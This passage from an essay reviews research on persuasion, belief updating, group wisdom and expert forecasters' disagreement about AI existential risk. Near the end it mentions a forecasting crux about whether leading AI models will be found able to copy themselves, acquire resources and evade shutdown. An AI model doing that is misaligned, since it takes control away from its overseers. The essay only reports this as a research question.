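When students saw a bare result, both sides reported moving in the direction it pointed. They moved apart only after reading the details. This is weaker evidence than it seems that fuller information helps people resist, because the details came with ready-made criticisms and students didn't have to find the weak points themselves. The pattern was also less clear when Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with 118 people. An unwelcome result barely moved either side, even before they read the details.

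A larger problem with the 1979 study is that students estimated how much their own views had changed. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment but asked people for their views before and after, and none found polarization, according to Guess and Coppock. Kuhn and Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that people do make a real shift from a moderate position to an extreme one after mixed evidence, but infrequently.

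The other problem is that everyone read the same two studies, so there was no control group. The experiment shows that people judge unwelcome evidence harshly, but not that they fail to update on it, since someone can think a study is badly done and still move slightly towards its conclusion.

### Better defence, no updating, or both?

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) measured attitudes directly by asking students the same six questions before and after they read arguments about gun control or affirmative action. They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students. They took the arguments from campaign groups and political parties because they suspected that earlier researchers had used material too dull to provoke a reaction. They told the students to be objective and to expect to explain the controversy to others.

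The students still rated arguments on their own side as stronger. In the second experiment they also wrote down their thoughts, and they tended to argue against the arguments they disagreed with and accept the ones they agreed with. Their attitudes became more extreme after they read a balanced set of arguments, especially among students who felt most strongly or knew most about politics. This is evidence for both claims, since the students produced rebuttals and didn't move towards the other side. But they read arguments for both sides, so the ones they agreed with may have made their attitudes more extreme.

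The politics students had probably also met many of these arguments before. If a student had once weighed the arguments on gun control fairly and chosen the side with the better ones, she would rate those arguments higher in the laboratory too. Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019), in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, raised this objection and tried to avoid the problem by asking 3,001 Americans about issues less often in the news, such as fracking and the gold standard. After choosing a side, participants read eight reasons for it, eight against it, or all sixteen, and then chose again.

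Of the 1,000 people who read both sides, only 85 switched. The rest became more confident, on average by about a third of a point on a nine-point scale. That average leaves out those who switched, so it doesn't show that the group as a whole became surer of its original views. People who read only the supporting reasons gained about twice as much confidence, so those reasons probably caused most of the rise.

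People who read only opposing reasons were about twice as likely to switch sides as those who read both sides. Those who didn't switch became very slightly less confident, and opposing reasons alone didn't make people surer of their position on any of the five issues. So the study found plenty of resistance to changing sides, but no sign that opposing arguments alone entrench people.

It did find biased judgment. Among those who read both sides, 234 people said they had made their first choice on a feeling, with no reasons. They still rated the reasons for their chosen side as better, which earlier deliberation can't easily explain.

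*Challenging people's political views and values makes them think even harder* (Erisen, Redlawsk and Erisen, 2017) looked more closely at the quality of people's defences. Binghamton University's *People think harder and produce better political arguments* describes the experiment, in which 541 people who leaned liberal or conservative read statements by an invented politician on illegal immigration, the economic crisis and Iran's nuclear programme. Half read statements that clashed with their ideology. Everyone then listed thoughts for and against the statements.

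Participants who disagreed with the politician listed more objections, gave more causal reasons for them and recognised more sides of the issue. The effect was stronger in people who knew more about politics. Participants who agreed with the politician also wrote more elaborate thoughts in support, so agreement can also make people think hard.

Erisen and colleagues conclude that people put this effort into defending their views instead of updating them. Their evidence that people defend their views is good but limited. They scored lists that people wrote in private, and a rich list of objections might not survive a capable opponent's replies. The experiment didn't end with a debate, so it can't show that meeting an argument helps a reader argue better later. A long list of objections to a politician's statement also doesn't show whether the writer's own opinion has shifted.

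### Discounting what other people found

People can fail to use each other's information even when they have no position to defend. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people in Chennai, India, to guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. Each person and a partner separately drew some balls from the same urn, looked at their colours and put them back. The two talked face to face before making private guesses. They shared the earnings from an accurate guess equally, so neither had a reason to mislead the other.

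A red ball is equally informative whoever draws it, but people's guesses responded 54% less to their partner's draws than to their own. This mistake cost them money, since an extra draw by a partner raised a person's earnings 82% less than an extra draw of their own.

To test whether poor communication between partners explained the discount, the experimenters told some participants exactly what their partner had drawn. Those participants discounted the information even more, by 87%. When participants heard the exact draws and also talked to their partner, the discount was 46%. In a second experiment, people sat beside their partner and watched the balls come out of the urn, and still gave those draws 41% less weight.

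The discount was smaller, 17%, among 4,489 people in Britain and the United States who did the task online. Most of them didn't know they were discounting their partner's draws. The 77% who said they had treated both sets of draws the same still gave their partner's 15% less weight. When participants no longer had to click a button to produce their own draws, the discount fell to 4%, which could be chance. Conlon and colleagues think people give extra weight to information they took some action to get.

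This task had a correct answer and no opposing arguments, so we can learn nothing from it about rebuttal. It does suggest that some apparent stubbornness in political experiments comes from a more general habit. Readers may give evidence too little weight even when a rationale conveys it perfectly and they understand it and have no wish to resist it. If Conlon and colleagues are right about the cause, having readers look up the evidence for themselves might help.

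### The search for backfire

The boldest argument against sharing reasons is that opposing information makes people hold their original view more strongly, an effect researchers call backfire or backlash. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some people became surer that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. The finding became famous, and for some years many scholars treated backfire as normal.

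Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later looked for the backfire effect on 52 issues and, as Stanley and colleagues note, found little evidence of it. By Guess and Coppock's count, Wood and Porter ran 36 versions of Nyhan and Reifler's design, and only one backfired. Backfire may still occur on particular topics. In two studies, Nyhan and his colleagues found that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of vaccination less willing to vaccinate.

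Guess and Coppock ran three experiments that supplied what the 1979 study lacked, by randomly deciding who read evidence for a policy, who read evidence against it and who read neither. The first, on gun control, took place less than three weeks after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando and involved more than 2,100 Americans. The other two covered the minimum wage and the death penalty. In none of them did either side move away from the evidence. (*Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections to the paper, none of which changes a conclusion.)

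In the minimum wage experiment, Democrats and Republicans both moved towards whichever argument they heard. Videos arguing for a higher minimum wage raised the hourly minimum that Democrats favoured by about $1.50, and videos arguing against one lowered it by about $1.40. Among Republicans, the increase was about $0.80 and the decrease about $1.05.

In the death penalty experiment, which reused the design of the 1979 studies, people's beliefs about deterrence changed more than their support for the policy. Among people with moderate views, each pro-deterrence study raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but hardly changed support for capital punishment. Someone can accept a fact from the other side and keep her position, particularly if that position is based on something else, such as a belief about what murderers deserve.

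This experiment also helps explain why the 1979 results misled people. The 118 participants who read one study on each side reported moving apart by even more than the Stanford students had. But when Guess and Coppock compared randomly assigned groups, they found that people had moved towards the evidence. People seem to be poor judges of how an argument has affected them.

Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide a minority who move the wrong way. Their topics may also have mattered less to participants than the beliefs people care about most. *Confronting core issues* reports a test of that possibility, in which researchers used GPT-3, an early language model, to write arguments against each participant's most deeply held positions. They found polarization only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic, so insults may polarize people even though reasons alone usually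 don't. Coppock (2016) drew on 20 survey experiments in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, whose title summarises how he thinks political information changes minds.

### Moving the same way without meeting

If both sides update in the same direction, why do they still disagree? Bayes' rule gives a simple answer. Suppose one person thinks a claim 20% likely and another thinks it 80% likely. They read a piece of evidence that both consider twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Each multiplies their odds by that likelihood ratio:

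20% is odds of 1 to 4, which become 2 to 4, or 33%

80% is odds of 4 to 1, which become 8 to 1, or 89%

Both people have treated the evidence in the same way and moved towards the claim, which is called parallel updating. The gap between them has narrowed only slightly in percentage points, from 60 to 56, and hasn't changed in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). The second person's odds were 16 times the first person's before they read the evidence, and they still are.

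A researcher who asked only whether each person believed the claim would record no change, because someone at 33% would still answer "no". A second piece of equally strong evidence would bring the doubter to 50%, and a third would bring her to 67%, when she would first count as having switched. A low switching rate, like the 85 in 1,000 that Stanley and colleagues found, is therefore compatible with a good deal of updating. Experts can also understand each other's arguments thoroughly without moving closer to agreement, as has happened with some forecasters.

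But two groups can move the same way and still be biased. Suppose the believer gives the evidence its full ratio of 2, while the doubter finds fault with it and gives it only 1.2. The believer goes from 80% to 89% as before, but the doubter goes from 20% to only 23%. Both move towards the claim, yet the gap between them grows from 60 to 66 points. Guess and Coppock's results are strong evidence against backfire, but they don't show whether each side gave unwelcome evidence as much weight as it deserved.

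### When distrust is reasonable

The doubter who settles on 1.2 may not be biased either. Suppose an honest analyst would come up with an argument this convincing 60% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. That is a ratio of 2. A paid advocate would find such an argument either way. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that the writer is an advocate, the ratio becomes:

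(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.80 / 0.65 ≈ 1.23

Two people can read the same argument equally carefully and change their views by different amounts because one trusts its author more. To find out whether a reader is biased, one would have to check whether she is as suspicious of advocates on her own side. If she isn't, she needs a reason for the difference.

A reader may also reasonably use what she already believes to judge whether new evidence is sound. If her bathroom scale shows that she has gained 20 kilograms overnight, she should conclude that the scale is broken. Similarly, a reader with good grounds for her view can be rational in rating an unwelcome study harshly. But it would be a mistake to treat the broken scale as further proof that her weight is unchanged. The supporters in 1979 who reported favouring the death penalty more after reading the details of a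 study against it seem to have made this mistake, unless they misjudged how their views had changed.

Dutilh Novaes argues that trust matters even before people weigh an argument, because they first have to notice it and then decide that its source is worth their time. That decision depends on whether they think the source is competent and well disposed towards them. Someone who suspects that drug companies want to sell vaccines at any cost may never read the evidence that vaccines are safe. Dutilh Novaes thinks this suspicion is not entirely unreasonable, even though it misleads people.

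Participants in most experiments don't choose which arguments to read, because researchers pay them or give them course credit to read what they are given. When Taber and Lodge let students choose among arguments from named groups, the students tended to pick groups on their own side. Posting full reasoning for opponents may therefore achieve less than it does in the laboratory.

Dutilh Novaes describes two people who did seem to change their minds because of arguments, and both had first come to respect the people making those arguments. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets funerals with anti-gay signs. She had encountered other views at her state school, but they hadn't affected her much. In 2009 she joined Twitter to spread the church's message and got into long, increasingly friendly arguments about scripture with David Abitbol, a Jewish web designer.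 She came to see inconsistencies in the church's teaching and left in 2012.

Derek Black, heir to a leading white nationalist family, became an outcast at college when other students found out. A few Jewish students kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinner. Black would cite a dozen studies on race and IQ, and the others would answer with many more recent ones and explain the statistics. Over a year or two, Black gave up these claims one at a time, still believing the rest, until none was left. Anyone who measured Black's overall position after a single dinner would probably have concluded that the argument had failed.

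Dutilh Novaes chose these two striking cases because the arguments seemed to work, and the evidence comes largely from what the people involved said afterwards. She accepts that friendship or a wish to belong may have influenced them more than the arguments did. Still, the cases suggest that an hour in a laboratory may be too short to show the effects a sustained exchange of reasons can have.

### What people gain besides a change of mind

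In *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents*, Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues found that people assume their opponents are less likely than their allies to have good reasons for their views. The more strongly people believe this, the more they doubt their opponents' intelligence and moral character. Reading arguments for the other side improved their impression of the people who hold it. A reader can come to think her opponents are thoughtful and still disagree with them.

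Talking to opponents may also teach people to argue better. Iordanou and Kuhn (2020), in *Contemplating the Opposition*, followed 127 pupils, mostly 10 and 11 years old, who were preparing for a class debate on whether their country should use gas or solar power. Over eight sessions, pairs of pupils held online conversations with other pairs. In some classes they always talked to pairs on the other side, and in the rest they talked only to pairs on their own side. Every pupil had access to the same 24 facts, so the information available did not differ between classes.

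The pupils wrote essays defending their position beforehand and afterwards. The share who made at least one claim backed by evidence rose from 68% to 94% among those who had talked to opponents, and stayed at a little over 60% among the others. The difference in improvement between the two groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

The result was clearer when pupils wrote an essay on a topic they hadn't discussed, whether to ban cigarette sales. Those who had talked to opponents went from an average of 1.5 evidence-backed claims to 4.4, while the others went from 1.4 to 2.7. Iordanou and Kuhn assigned whole classes to each condition, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the classes. But the essay result comes closer than Erisen and colleagues' lists to showing that people carry an improved skill into a new argument.

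The pupils' improvement doesn't look much like entrenchment, either. By the end of the first year, ten of those who had talked to opponents mentioned a weakness in their own position, compared with two of the others. Iordanou and Kuhn followed 44 pupils through a second year on a new topic, genetically modified food. About half of those who talked to opponents then acknowledged a weakness in their own side, compared with fewer than one in ten of the rest. They often went on to answer the objection, but they had noticed it. The children had no long-held views on energy, and adults with more at stake might be less candid.

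Researchers can also ask people to produce the opposing reasons themselves. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 students argue about divisive issues such as abortion law. Some defended their own position, and others defended the opposite one while pretending to believe it. They either wrote a statement or debated someone in an anonymous chat. Other students judged who had argued better and who was pretending, and participants earned more for winning on both counts.

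Students who wrote in defence of the opposite side moved 0.91 standard deviations towards it or towards the middle. Those who debated for the opposite side moved 0.61 according to the results section, though the abstract gives 0.51. Much of the change remained two to six weeks later. Both groups also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, but only the debaters still did at the follow-up. The comparison between the two groups is shaky because Gamba and colleagues ran the debates first and the writing sessions later instead of assigning students at random. Only 52 students were in the writing group.

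Even students who debated for their own side moved slightly towards their opponents, by 0.19 standard deviations. They had spent the session meeting and answering opposing arguments, as the entrenchment account describes, but on average this didn't harden their views. Students whom the judges picked as the better arguers didn't change their minds any more than the others.

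## The case that shared reasoning makes a group's errors alike

Most people in the experiments that tested for backfire moved at least slightly towards the arguments they read. This worries some researchers, because if a persuasive rationale contains a mistake, everyone who accepts it will make the same mistake, and their errors will no longer cancel out when the group votes or averages. The group may also stop exploring alternatives that nobody believes in any more, including the right one.

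### How many independent voters a group is worth

Give each member of a group a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let v be the variance of one member's score, and let r be the correlation between any two members' scores. When r is 0, knowing that one member is right says nothing about whether another is. When r is 1, they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the average score of n members is:

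(nv + n(n − 1)rv) / n² = v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The n(n − 1)rv comes from the pairs of members, whose errors reinforce each other if r is above 0. With m fully independent members, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Srinivasan and colleagues' formula for experts with overlapping evidence has the same form, so here too extra members soon stop helping.

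Suppose three independent voters are each right 70% of the time. The chance that their majority is right is:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three perfectly correlated voters are right only 70% of the time, because they amount to one voter. Between independence and perfect correlation, the majority's accuracy depends on how the correlation arises. In the simplest case, all three adopt one member's answer on a fraction r of the questions and answer the rest independently.

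| Correlation r | Independent voters the three are worth | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 78.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 74.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 70.8% |

If sharing their reasoning moved these voters from the top row to the bottom row, it would also have to raise each member's accuracy from 70% to about 77.5% for the vote to be as accurate as before.

Independence helps a group only if its members are usually right. If each of three members is right 40% of the time, an independent majority is right 35.2% of the time, so the group would do better to follow any one member. That is why the puzzle groups had little to lose by talking.

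### Seeing other people's estimates

The best-known experiment on this danger is by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They had 144 students in Zurich estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders recorded in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, in separate cubicles, and estimated each quantity five times. Between attempts they saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's individual estimates on others, and nothing on the rest. Their pay depended only on how accurate their estimates were, so nobody gained by conforming.

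Seeing other people's estimates made the students' own estimates much less diverse but hardly changed the error of the group's combined estimate. A simple identity connects these quantities, if all of them are measured in squared distances:

error of the average = average individual error − diversity

Suppose two people guess the weight of a 100-kilogram pig, and one guesses 90 kilograms and the other 130. Their average guess is 110, which has a squared error of 100. Their individual squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500, and the diversity of their guesses is 400. If they see each other's guesses and both settle on 110, the diversity falls to zero. The squared error of their average is still 100, but the average individual squared error has fallen from 500 to 100.

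Lorenz and colleagues found that the combined estimate improved slightly under social influence, especially when students saw the group average. Hopkin, in the *Scientific American* podcast *Wisdom of Crowds Withers with Peeks*, instead told listeners that social influence can "render the crowd incorrect". Lorenz and colleagues suspected that the improvement came from a quirk of their questions. Most students guessed too low, while a few guessed far too high and pulled up the average. On the murder question, the average first estimate was 838 and the truth was 198. Seeing an inflated average probably drew the low guesses up towards the truth. Because huge guesses distort the average, they judged the groups by the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of such guesses and came to 174 on that question.

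In *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, Farrell (2011) pointed out that individual students had become more accurate. This follows from the identity above, since diversity fell and the combined error didn't rise. In their reply, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) warned of "collective tunnel vision". Farrell was asking whether the members had learned, while Lorenz's team cared about what an outsider could learn from the group.

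An outsider, such as a government consulting 12 experts, may use the spread of their estimates to judge how wrong they could be. That spread can become a less reliable guide once the experts have seen each other's estimates. After students in Zurich did so, the truth lay closer to the edge of the group's range. The truth is most central when six of 12 estimates lie on each side of it, and sharing reduced the number on the smaller side by about one. The students also became more confident, which was partly justified because their own estimates had improved.

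Later work suggests that the effect of sharing depends on a group's first estimates. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a mathematical model to argue that influence can't be judged good or bad in general, because its effect depends on how diverse and accurate those estimates are. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that groups were more likely to improve after exchanging estimates when their first estimates included a long tail of very high ones. Those few estimates dominate a plain average. Interaction gives some members more influence than others, and an influential member is unlikely to be one of the few with a very high estimate.

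The Zurich students saw estimates without the reasons behind them, so their results are evidence about sharing answers alone. Seeing reasons might have persuaded more of them and made their estimates even more alike, or it might have helped them tell which estimates to ignore.

### Inheriting someone else's theory

In an experiment published in 2019, researchers in Lille studied what a written explanation adds. They asked students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Moving the weights closer to the axle makes the wheel easier to spin by lowering its moment of inertia, and placing them off balance can give it a faster start by shifting its centre of mass. The students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next in the chain saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds.

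In 14 chains, students passed on only their designs. The wheels' average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of 154. Students also took a test of their understanding, in which they saw pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster. The fifth students did no better on this test than the first.

In another 14 chains, students also wrote down a theory of how the wheel worked and passed it on. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Overall understanding again barely changed, although the last students in these chains understood slightly more.

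These averages obscure how the theories' effects differed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia alone, 17 received one about the centre of mass alone, and only six received one that covered both. The other 18 theories were irrelevant. Students who had read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They understood inertia better than students who had received no theory, but understood the centre of mass less well. The reverse was true of students who had read about the centre of mass.

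The theories probably had this effect by narrowing what people tried. Students who received no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same gap in understanding, since they had never seen what an unbalanced wheel does.

With only two factors to learn about, the gain on one made up for the loss on the other. The researchers expect a partial theory to do more harm when many factors matter, but they didn't test this. A chain is also a harsh test of sharing reasons, because each person hears only one predecessor's theory. Together, a student with the inertia theory and one with the centre-of-mass theory would have had the full explanation. And nobody filtered out bad theories, whereas Claidière and colleagues passed on only correct arguments in their puzzle chain.

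In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave networks of 16 people a complex problem to solve. When a person's contacts were also connected to each other, members gathered more diverse information but came up with less diverse theories. So sharing may help a group collect facts but reduce the range of explanations it considers.

### Ending the search too early

David Lazer and Allan Friedman built an influential model of this second danger in 2007. Simulated agents search a landscape where each point is a possible solution and higher points are better solutions. An agent climbs in small steps and stops when no nearby point is higher, which may leave it on a low peak. It can also copy a better solution from an agent it is connected to. In a fully connected group, everyone soon copies the best solution found so far and the search ends. If each agent is connected to only a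 few others, good solutions spread slowly, and someone may find a higher peak in the meantime. The fully connected groups found worse solutions in the long run.

Experiments with people have produced conflicting results on whether groups do better when information spreads slowly. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, groups in a data science competition found better solutions in every trial when their networks spread information slowly. *Collective minds* describes an experiment in which Derex and Boyd asked groups of six to discover virtual chemical compounds. Groups got further when they worked in pairs and swapped partners twice than when all six worked together throughout. But Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that groups did better when their networks spread information quickly. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*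 reproduced both results in simulations by changing how members decide what to copy.

*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) offers another explanation, which bears more directly on sharing reasons. Its simulated agents have different skills, so each can see improvements that others miss. An agent can copy a better solution, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, or it can collaborate by asking its neighbours what they would try next in its position. Groups of 16 agents that only copied did better when arranged in a line, with each agent communicating only with those next to it, than when fully connected, but the reverse was true when they only collaborated.

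Copying in this model resembles sharing only answers. It raised the average member's performance, but the group's best solution was worse than if everyone had worked alone. Collaborating is closer to a favourable version of sharing reasoning, because agents get new ideas for their own solution without having to adopt anyone else's. Akçakır and colleagues found that a well-connected group can get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

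Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* shows that harm can arise even when people share only honest evidence and draw sensible conclusions from it. In its example, four medical researchers are deciding whether to use a new treatment. They think it 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% likely to be better than the old one. Only the two who favour the new treatment try it, and using the old one teaches nobody anything about the new one. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both trials suggest it is worse. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

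If all four see both results, they multiply their odds by (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9. The most optimistic researcher drops from 66% to 46%, and the others end up lower still. All four now use the old treatment, so they produce no new evidence that could correct them. If the optimist had seen only her own result, she would have dropped to 56% and run another trial. The chance of two misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

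Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each set-up 10,000 times. Researchers arranged in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results, settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who saw everyone's results, but they took much longer. When only one researcher in a group of six was still trying the new treatment, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round as the most reliable network of that size.

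The result depends on people testing only treatments they believe in. If trials of the new treatment continued regardless of what anyone believed, later results would tend to correct the early ones.

The ring's advantage also depends on the problem being hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied these numbers. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also had less to gain from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and the ring always did. The fully connected group took 20 rounds on average,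 while the ring took 1,977.

Restricting communication therefore helps only when the options are hard to tell apart, the group is small and each person collects little data. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies. Some researchers could keep testing a treatment that looks worse, or the group could demand more data before giving up on it, while everyone still sees all the evidence. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, fully connected groups did better than rings when agents often tried the option they thought worse. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, note that the mechanisms that keep alternatives under study can also stop scientists from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

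### What agreement is worth

When members of a group agree, an outsider may reasonably take this as a sign that they are right. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier show in *How wise is the crowd* that this inference holds under a wide range of conditions if people answer independently and share no bias. Agreement is also a sign, though a weaker one, that the members are competent, because an incompetent person can be right by luck.

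Suppose a question has five possible answers, and two experts each have a 60% chance of being right and a 10% chance of choosing each wrong answer. If they work separately, both are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They choose the same wrong answer with probability only 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04, because people who err independently usually choose different wrong answers. So if the experts agree, the chance that they are right is 0.36/0.40, or 90%.

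Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when people share a bias. Most people who work alone on the bat-and-ball problem wrongly answer "10 cents", so they agree because they made the same mistake. In six experiments with 1,197 people in Britain, Pfänder and colleagues found that participants treated agreement as a sign of accuracy and competence, but less so when the people who agreed were systematically biased. However, Pfänder and colleagues also cite evidence that people often fail to notice when opinions depend on each other.

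The second expert might instead read the first one's reasoning before answering. If she then adopts the first answer half the time and works independently otherwise, the two will agree more often, but their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right. They agree on the right answer with probability 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48, and on a wrong one with probability 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.22. The chance that they are right when they agree falls from 90% to 69%.

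She could instead check the reasoning. Suppose she accepts 95% of correct reasoning and 30% of incorrect reasoning. When she accepts the first expert's answer, the chance that it is right is:

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.57 / 0.69 ≈ 83%

If the second expert were a better checker and accepted only 5% of incorrect reasoning, her agreement would make it 97% likely that the first expert was right, higher than if the two had worked separately. She could plausibly check arithmetic that well. But a reader who finds wrong arguments as convincing as right ones, as Scott Alexander did with ancient history, would accept both equally often, and her agreement would leave the first expert's chance of being right at 60%.

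## Expert forecasters who understood each other and did not converge

Nobody can yet check a forecast for the year 2100, so long-range forecasting is a hard test of whether people learn from each other's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run this test twice. Both times, capable people spent weeks or months considering each other's rationales and still disagreed widely.

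### Four months of persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. About half of its 169 participants were experts on such subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament had 172 questions and four stages, and put superforecasters and experts together in teams.

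Ordinary forecasting contests reward accuracy, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works badly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The organisers therefore needed something else to reward, and according to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they designed the tournament to encourage persuasive rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Unlike the experts in the *Tell Me Why* model, participants therefore had an incentive to share their best arguments.

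The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion didn't materially change either group's forecasts. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where the result was unlikely to embarrass them. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

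The overestimate is better evidence for this explanation than the extreme long-run forecasts are, because it is clearly a mistake about what other people think. The forecasts could equally come from a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses humans.

Some readers thought the participants hadn't engaged enough. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Damien Laird recalled that comments and messages became less frequent over time. Peter McCluskey, who took part, had spent so long on the forum LessWrong that he was unprepared to explain to doubters why he thought AI was underhyped.

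### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute designed its next study partly to test these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The organisers expected them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, above 10%.

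The sceptics read essays on AI risk beforehand, and most of them questioned outside experts in three seminars. Both groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with one opponent, in which they summarised each other's views. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
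|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it is unclear whether they moved towards the other side. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had become more hopeful because policymakers and the public were responding to AI. Only one gave a reason that sounds like the result of an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose.

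Neither study had a group that saw only the other side's forecasts, or one that reconsidered alone over the same period, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 25% to 20% came from the arguments, the forecasts themselves or the news. The arguments might have drawn people together while something else pushed them apart. The organisers also chose the participants because they disagreed. The sceptics had already taken part in the tournament and still put the risk below 1%, so anyone its arguments had moved above that figure was not eligible.

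The participants seemed to understand each other. Afterwards, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics wrote that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory shouldn't count for too much without real examples. The concerned participants listed much the same points for the sceptical side. The sceptics correctly reported the other side's arguments that AI is advancing fast, that giving it safe goals is a hard technical problem, and that competition discourages caution.

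This is good evidence that the gap didn't come from a lack of engagement, though the organisers themselves judged how well the lists matched. Participants didn't have to write a summary that their opponents would accept as their own, as in an ideological Turing test, and some thought the other group had misunderstood them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the argument that survival would also require many things to go right.

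Academics in adversarial collaborations report similarly mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Few had abandoned their original theory, but many had learned when it held and when their opponent's did, which forecasters who disagree about 2100 can't find out by running a joint experiment.

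### Looking for a crux

The organisers asked participants to look for cruxes, which in this study were questions whose answers would change someone's forecast for 2100 and would usually be known by 2030. The group suggested about 250 possible cruxes. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event in question was and what they would forecast for 2100 if it happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an excellent crux. Alice thinks extinction is 1% likely and Bob thinks it is 40% likely. Both would put it at 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it doesn't. Almost all of their disagreement is about the chance of such growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. By 2030, they will nearly agree about extinction, whether or not the growth happens.

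The best crux in the project was much weaker. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair they call Blake and Yael.

| | Chance that METR reaches this conclusion | Forecast for 2100 now | Forecast if it does | Forecast if it doesn't |
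|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

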